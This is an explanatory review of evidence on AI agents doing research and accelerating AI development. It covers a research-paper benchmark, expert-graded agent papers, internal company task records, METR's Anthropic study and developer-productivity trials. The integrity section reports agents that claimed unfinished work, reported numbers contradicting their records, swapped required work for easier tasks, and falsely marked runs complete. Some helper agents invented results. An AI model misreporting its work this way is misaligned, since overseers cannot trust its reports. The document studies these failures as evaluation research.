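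The scientists also described what a successful paper would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into instructions and a rubric, and the scientists made 112 edits to these. Some edits replaced vague wording with a measurable target. For example, one task, about choosing where to take the next measurement in an experiment, originally asked for improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version defines the best outcome as matching the older methods' accuracy on at least four of the five functions, with at most half the measurements.

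Agents see all these requirements before they start, whereas ResearchClawBench hides its rubric. They also get the original paper, its code and data, and internet access. They have no time limit and can resume up to five times if they stop early. Tasks that need graphics processors come with eight H200s.

A submission has to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper's claims match its code and the records of its experiments.
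- **Completeness:** the agent has supplied every required file and record.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

To be valid, a submission must satisfy every item under all three. Lee and colleagues tested nine agents on all 15 tasks, and none of the 135 submissions was valid. The scientist's rubric in this table covers both completeness and sufficiency:

| Model | Integrity items met | Items met on the scientist's rubric | Papers that passed on integrity |
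|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

Although every agent scored zero, there were large differences between them. Occasional failures add up, as they do on long coding jobs, so a strict rule can fail work that is mostly good. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the sufficiency items, GPT-6 Astra passed four tasks, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed three each, and Fable 5 passed two. The table also shows newer models improving. Opus 5.5 met 80% of the items on the scientist's rubric, compared with 67% for Opus 5, and its integrity figure was 90%, compared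 with 60% for Opus 5.

### Where the papers failed

Integrity was the most striking problem, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed on it. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Some submissions had more than one of these problems.

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions as not honest, but some of the errors look more like carelessness. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings, but wrote a program that ran them at only one. It then used that program's list of experiments to check whether it had finished. The list left out four planned runs, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete. Such a mistake would still mislead a reader, but better checking could fix it even if the model became no more honest.

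Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent accepted weak evidence that its work was complete or correct. In 34, it noticed that it was missing a requirement but carried on instead of trying another approach. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the agents that carried on. Its method for modelling the forces between atoms missed the target for using less data and did worse than the old method on three further materials. The agent recognised these shortcomings, wrote the paper anyway and reported them. This was a failure under the rubric, but it may have been a reasonable decision, because nobody has pursued these directions before and so nobody knows whether every target is achievable.

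Many of the failures concerned records. In 128 submissions, a required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the experiments or a log of each training run, was missing or inadequate. Readers need these records to trace and trust a result, but their absence doesn't show that the agent got the science wrong. The judge found missed scientific targets in 83 submissions but not in the other 52. As with ResearchClawBench, there are no human scores for comparison.

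For any one agent, longer runs were not associated with better papers. Across agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro typically took 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.9 hours, yet Sol did much better. Extra time may still help, because the harder tasks may also take longer, which would hide any benefit.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and an item counted as met only if Astra marked it as met at least three times. To check these grades, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists anonymised papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether the papers achieved their goals. The rubric covered 75% of their criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and Astra agreed with only 64% of the covered ones. For example, one scientist complained that a paper described earlier work without explaining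 how that work had motivated the new method, but Astra had given the paper full marks for this.

The comparison starts from the experts' criticisms, so it can show that Astra misses faults that experts see, but not whether it also finds faults that they would dismiss. A judge that failed everything would also have agreed with all 41. So the study is better evidence that the papers had serious problems than that none deserved to pass.

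Astra also came first in the ranking it produced, and the scientists reviewed none of its papers. Lee and colleagues chose it as a judge partly because it gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade all four times it graded them, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a consistent judge can still favour its own work. Astra's lead would be more convincing if Opus 5.5 or the scientists had ranked the same papers.

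### Two papers graded by the people who knew the answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used expert graders instead. The study gave an agent the central question of each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for analysing tables can handle reliably. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work on each question as if for a conference.

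Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for experiments and full web access. They did all the engineering without help, except for one harness bug that the researchers had to patch. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented processors that kept crashing. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

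The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on tables tried a few ways to detect the change in data, failed, and argued that the model's internal workings contained no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experiments hard to understand and its writing so hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

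More time or money probably wouldn't have helped much, because the agents left over half of their model budgets unspent. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. They also ignored the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review.

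Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their final papers. But the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 tasks in *Into the Unknown*, and the judge found false claims of completed work in nine. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between a paper and its records. The instructions may also have made a difference. In the Kirgis study, the main agent was told to check its helper agents' work, and it caught five invented or misreported results before they reached the papers.

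### The limits of two cases

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Rejection from NeurIPS is also not unusual, and when the conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The very low scores and detailed criticisms are stronger evidence than the rejections.

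The two reviewers, both co-authors of the study, also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have favoured their own approach. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence. To reduce the effect of such views, the team recorded its collaborators' predictions in advance. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better.

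To find out whether the model or the harness caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the task on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. These repeated problems make it less likely that the original harness caused the failures. The study didn't test Claude Fable 5, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had restricted, or the newer models that did best on *Into the Unknown*.

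### What protection from memorisation costs

Unpublished questions are scarce because each needs an expert who has thought about it and is willing to keep it private. *Into the Unknown* has only 15, so an agent that produces a valid paper 10% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of scoring zero. SWE-bench Verified, by comparison, has 500 tasks and needs no experts to grade them. Among the open-ended tests, only FrontierMath Erdős combines new questions with cheap and reliable grading, and only because mathematics has proof checkers.

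Comparing models over time is also difficult. If the next shadow evaluation (Kirgis and colleagues' name for their method) uses different questions and reviewers, a higher score could reflect a better model, easier questions or more lenient reviewers. Reusing the same questions would solve this problem but bring back the risk of contamination. The paper on personas is already public. Lee and colleagues have published their tasks, rubrics and agents' papers, so a future agent with internet access could read both the task and earlier agents' attempts at it.

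Evaluators could keep some questions private for later models. They could also mix human papers with AI papers without telling the reviewers which is which. This would show how often human work passes and whether reviewers are biased against AI, but it would take even more of the experts' time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. If they give every model the same questions and reviewers, differences between the scores will be much easier to interpret.

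## Records from inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Staff at AI companies work on unpublished research questions every day. They now hand much of that work to coding agents, and the companies can check afterwards how it went. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the laboratories. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each released some. On one reading of OpenAI's and Google's records, agents are reliable only on jobs that take a person about 15 minutes. But METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

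### What each company counts

In September 2026 OpenAI analysed tasks that members of its research organisation had given to coding agents since January. The group includes managers and people who build infrastructure as well as scientists. An AI classifier marked each task as a success or a failure based on evidence of how it had turned out. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would take, but did not say who made the estimates or whether they were for someone who already knew OpenAI's code.

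OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which can substantially affect the reported success rate. If a classifier finds 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 unclear cases, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

The September report also counted tasks as successes when humans had helped. In the four-to-eight-hour group, more than half of the successful tasks had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI's November follow-up reports tasks that agents complete "on their own". Counting only unaided work would cut the September success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks by more than half, so the two reports' figures don't form a single consistent series.

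Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level instruction under human supervision, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, and no task that Anthropic measured ran without supervision. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic put February's share below 1% and disclosed that its models had made the ratings.

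Scores on that index can be high even when humans do a lot of repair work. If Claude does four-fifths of a job and a researcher fixes the rest, the job counts as led by Claude, but an evaluator who counts only unaided successes would record a failure.

Google has released less. The writer and investor Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Google published a chart much like OpenAI's with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for only one period. The chart therefore doesn't show a trend.

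### Good at watching, worse at building

OpenAI's November figures vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI gives three of these success rates, and iXBT reports the other two:

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

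The two lowest rates are for building software, although agents had nearly perfect scores on the repaired SWE-bench Pro by then. Few colleagues' requests are as carefully written as that benchmark's instructions. Broader categories show the same pattern. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

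Because of these differences, the overall success rate depends on which tasks people delegate. At the rates above, a team that gives its agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks would see them succeed 52% of the time. If the team learns to use them for monitoring and makes that three-quarters of the tasks, the rate rises to about 66% with no change in the model. The rate can also fall as agents improve, if people respond by giving them harder work. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement it reports.

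OpenAI has one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers were posting fewer questions in a main internal help channel, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that the questions had moved to. Several teams held sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents were evidently solving problems for these people, though mostly the kinds that the table shows they handle well.

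### A quarter of an hour at 80%

Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He estimates that the same companies' models should manage tasks of roughly 6 and 9 hours on METR's scale, given their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those tasks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that the gap is widening, because the task length for agents inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than would be forecast from benchmarks.

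OpenAI's main results allow a rough check. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can place each group at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two points for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
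| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October agrees with Naam's figure, but partly by coincidence. He raised OpenAI's number to allow for requests that no agent could have fulfilled, which this calculation does not do. This calculation also extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If success on the longer group had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. The 50% horizon would barely change, because it is much closer to the data.

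The order of magnitude holds up, and Naam's claim about the trend holds for the 80% horizon only. A horizon that doubles every four months would grow 3.4-fold in seven months, but the implied 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold in that time. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's chart. METR's own results had shown the same gap between the two horizons in late 2025, and the stall at 80% ended within months.

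Neither row suggests that agents have stopped improving at OpenAI's work. The odds of success on a two-to-four-hour task nearly tripled in seven months, though changes in delegation could account for most of the increase.

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On October's curve, an agent working alone would complete a task of three working days about 17% of the time. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and doesn't specify a success rate, so the claim may be true, but few managers would consider an agent that fails this often self-sufficient.

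### What has to match before dividing

A ratio of 33 is meaningful only if both horizons measure hours for people equally familiar with the project. METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take newcomers to a project. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, METR's horizon has to be shortened by as much as tenfold before the two are compared, which would lower the ratios to about 3 for OpenAI and 4 for Google. If OpenAI's estimates describe a newcomer, the ratios stay at 33 and 41. OpenAI doesn't specify which in its September report, so the size of the gap is uncertain by about a factor of ten, though there is probably a gap either way.

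The tasks also differ. METR states its tasks clearly and checks that they are solvable, whereas a researcher may ask for something vague or impossible, or the agent's tools may break. If 15% of requests inside a company fail for such reasons, regardless of length, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as flat as OpenAI's for October, this cuts the 80% horizon to an eighth, but cuts the 50% horizon by less than half. A modest share of such requests could therefore produce much of the gap, and would also keep the 80% horizon low while the 50% horizon grows. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, so the remaining gap depends on how many such requests he assumes.

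An agent that fails at a hopeless request doesn't necessarily lack ability, but a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised has to deal with the failure whatever its cause. METR's horizon measures what an agent can do with a clear assignment, while Naam's measures how far a company can rely on the agent.

The third thing to match is how much help the agent gets. METR gives an agent no guidance during a task. In an office, a colleague might correct the agent halfway through and get a good result a minute later. Counting this as a failure understates how useful the agent is to its users, while counting it as a success overstates how independently it works. Likewise, Google's 9 minutes would confirm OpenAI's 16 only if Google had timed its tasks and treated help as OpenAI did.

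Naam also calculates the longer horizon in each of his comparisons from index scores, using the five-point rule of thumb, so it is not a measured result.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how fast the company's models were improving, and why. It published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of code and agent spending, and about 15 interviews with senior staff.

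The main result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

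METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this share very uncertain. If "acceleration" means the 0.9 added to the old pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of it and everything else for about 0.2. Without the additional AI, Anthropic would then be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, and the AI multiplies that by about 1.6.

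METR says 1.9 could be too high for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general usefulness. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. If the normal pace were a quarter higher than the one METR measured, the ratio would be 1.5. But the pace could rise further as agents take over more research tasks.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR has since found a fault in the opposite direction, judging that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR accepts no payment for such work, though the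 companies give it free access to their models, and its record here doesn't suggest that it shapes its findings to please Anthropic.

### A hundred pages, mostly redacted where it matters

Readers can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could still disclose what kinds of data it had seen, that there were redactions, and whether a conclusion depended on redacted material, as several did. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

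Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

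McCandlish's argument makes sense for technical methods. It is much weaker for results such as the share of tasks of each length that agents complete, which OpenAI has published without obviously showing rivals how to build such agents. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a given redaction protects the world or the company.

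### One jump or a steeper line

Judging only by Anthropic's released models, one could instead conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic's figures partly supported this at the time. AECI had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equal to five months of ordinary progress, but Claude Opus 4.7, released after it, scored only one point above.

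Such a jump could have several ordinary causes. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and caught up. The company might also have increased its training compute unusually sharply, which would bring future progress forward without making it faster. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it may be a much larger model.

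METR's main figure, a ratio with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, can't by itself rule out a one-time jump of 5.8 points. On top of the old trend, such a jump would raise a year's progress from 13.6 to 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. A straight line fitted through models spread evenly over that year, with the jump in the middle, would have a slope 1.6 times the old one, which is within METR's interval.

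The order in which the scores rose counts against a one-time jump, after which later models should follow a line parallel to the old one. METR had scores for three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October, and thezvi argues that a single jump can't explain the scores once those models are included. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This evidence makes a steeper trend more likely than a single jump, but it depends on models that outsiders can't test.

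The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, according to Naam, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out training compute but not company spending on staff, data or experiments. Such causes are hard to separate in OpenAI's records. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but they also used more agents and had much more computing power than before.

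Agents are also an input to research. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, up from $600 in mid-August, and the heaviest users used about ten times that. An economist who counts this as spending and an evaluator who counts it as AI may be counting the same dollars. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of spending would require estimating how much progress the company would have made if it had spent that money on people and experiments instead.

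### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure than 1.9. In October, those using the most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that figure. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median with Mythos Preview was about four, according to gentic.news.

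METR treats the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, because people answered informal Slack polls with little thought. It also notes that a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the company. If AI makes 40% of the work twelve times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes 1/(0.6 + 0.4/12) ≈ 1.6 times faster, which happens to match the AI multiplier implied by METR's figures. The staff's estimates could therefore be accurate for the parts of their jobs they had in mind and still greatly overstate the company's overall speedup.

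OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, a question whose answers are harder to inflate. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone who would give up 40% of their team believes that 60 people with agents produce at least as much as 100 without, a gain of about 1.7 times. A team with a real twelvefold gain could give up 92% of its people and break even. The two companies' staff may differ, and colleagues bring knowledge and ideas that a headcount doesn't capture, but the contrast suggests that people report much smaller gains when they have to say what they would give up.

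In a survey of several groups by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, probably because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated their gains.

The amount of code merged can be counted without asking anyone's opinion, but the count doesn't measure how much the code is worth. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic gets done, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

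He uses standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before agents. If research needed code and other work in a fixed ratio, even instant coding would free only the half spent on coding, so code and research could at most double. That model doesn't fit an eightfold rise in code. Under a common alternative, the Cobb–Douglas model, more code can partly make up for less of other inputs, and an eightfold rise in code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

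The argument's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a LessWrong discussion of the argument by Kwa, a commenter describes being able to test many more product ideas without finding good ones more often. In that situation, the amount of code multiplies without a matching increase in useful output.

### How unreliable agents can speed up research

Naam's 16 minutes and METR's 1.9 are compatible because an agent can be useful without being reliable. Suppose an agent completes 46% of tasks that would each take a researcher three hours. Writing the instructions and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The average time per task is then 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes, so the researcher works 1.5 times as fast as without the agent.

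That gain shrinks as checking takes longer, and disappears if instructions and checks take 83 minutes. Some of OpenAI's researchers complain of work that looks finished but needs substantial correction. Running agents side by side increases the gain, because the person can do something else while they work. iXBT reports that by mid-October, over two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four at once.

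Anthropic's staff told METR in interviews that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting people, not through contributions of its own, although METR saw signs that this may soon change. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with every main idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training researchers said the same of GPT-6 Astra, but told OpenAI that they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with its coding agent, Codex. One said his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

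The two findings also concern different kinds of progress. AECI rises when models get better at well-specified, checkable tasks, while OpenAI's 80% horizon rises only when they stop failing at vague requests in a large and changing codebase. Models can improve rapidly at the first kind of task while barely improving at the second.

A comparison with OpenAI still counts against METR's explanation. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have sped up similarly. Yet OpenAI's internal index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's index for the whole field, and OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its own version. The difference could be due to Anthropic catching up. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from closing the gap with the leaders, and a company that is behind can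 copy what already works. OpenAI also paused some training over the summer, which could have contributed to the difference. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing monthly success rates on its own tasks, broken down by task length and with human help counted separately.

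## What coding agents do to developers' output

People who estimate how much AI speeds up their own work, as Anthropic's staff did, can be wrong about whether it speeds them up at all. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The tools in that experiment are now long out of date, and later studies of larger groups mostly point to gains. But these studies measure different things, from hours spent on a task to apps released, and the gains get smaller as software gets closer to reaching its users.

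### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether AI was allowed for each issue. Because the tasks were already fixed, developers couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

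The developers earned $150 an hour and could use any AI tool when AI was allowed. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. The result is the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers predicted fairly well which issues would take longer than others, but they misjudged how AI would affect their time.

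Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of their time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The study had only 16 developers, so the researchers could not measure how much each factor contributed.

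Most of these conditions are absent when someone starts a small project or works on unfamiliar code. Earlier experiments found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster, but they used set exercises such as writing a very basic web server. So although the trial shows that developers' impressions of AI can be badly wrong, it doesn't show that the tools of early 2025 slowed developers in general.

### Developers who won't work without AI

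METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more varied projects. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

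Both of the later intervals include zero. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the change from +19% to −18% is slightly more than two standard errors, so it is probably not just noise. But the ten returning developers chose to come back, and METR considers the whole trial an unreliable guide to how much AI helps.

More developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, which is a problem for METR's study. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to decline to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

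Developers who did take part could still withhold tasks, and between 30% and 50% of them said they had. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR thinks that only a minority of tasks were withheld, but even a few can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has one such issue and nine others that take two hours each without AI, and that AI saves 5% on the nine. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, or by half. If the developer withholds the long issue, the measured saving is 5%.

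Some problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks where they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken. AI could also change the result, for example by adding more tests or documentation, so tasks that took the same time didn't always represent the same amount of work.

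METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding up these developers by early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the effect of recent models "material acceleration". The refusals show that developers value AI, but some may value it because it makes work easier, as several said in the first trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, estimates an overall speed-up of 6%, with a range of 5% to 25% across different tasks and developers. To explore how much of the speed-up selection might hide, its author combined some of the higher estimates and got 20%, but did not offer this as a best guess.

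METR said it was changing the design and listed six ways to continue. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, so that fewer developers refuse to take part. It could set the tasks itself, so that developers could not withhold any. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but developers would be more likely to refuse, and the experiment would need more of them for the same precision. The other three options are to use records of real work, better questionnaires, and tests of agents working alone.

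The survey of technical workers mentioned in the previous section, which METR published in May 2026, covered 349 people, 87 of them software engineers. METR asked mainly about the value of their work, because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to save many hours on an interactive dashboard that they might never have built without it, so the time saved would be much larger than the value gained. *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) reports median estimates of a 1.4 to 2 times gain in value and a 3 times gain in speed. A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong in 2025.

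### A company that asked for twice the output

Company records also avoid the problem of refusal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, using data on 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

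The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things changed at the company too, so AI may not explain the whole increase. To estimate AI's effect, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change in output among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises 1.5-fold while those colleagues' output rises 1.2-fold, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25-fold.

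Their preferred estimate is 1.46-fold. Since 2.09 is 1.46 × 1.43, about half of the proportional rise came from changes other than the developers' own use of AI. Some of those changes may still involve AI, such as automated reviewers that also handle the work of people who don't use coding agents.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When He and colleagues estimated a single average change in output at adoption, different statistical methods gave increases of about 14% to 42%, and one of the lower results was not statistically significant. In their preferred estimate, output rises by about 12% when a developer starts using AI, and the rest of the gain comes as the developer uses it more. But productive people also produce more AI-written code, so heavy use may be partly a result of high output. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so a developer who adopts one at the start of a busy period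 will seem to gain from it.

A public target also tempts people to inflate the count. The simplest way is to split work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, though some of that growth could be wordier code. The number of pull requests for new features and bug fixes also rose faster than the total. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These findings are good evidence that the developers weren't simply gaming the target, but they don't show what the extra code was worth. For instance, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional bug fixes dealt with old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

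### Who reads the extra code

Pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company coped mainly by automating reviews:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
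| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

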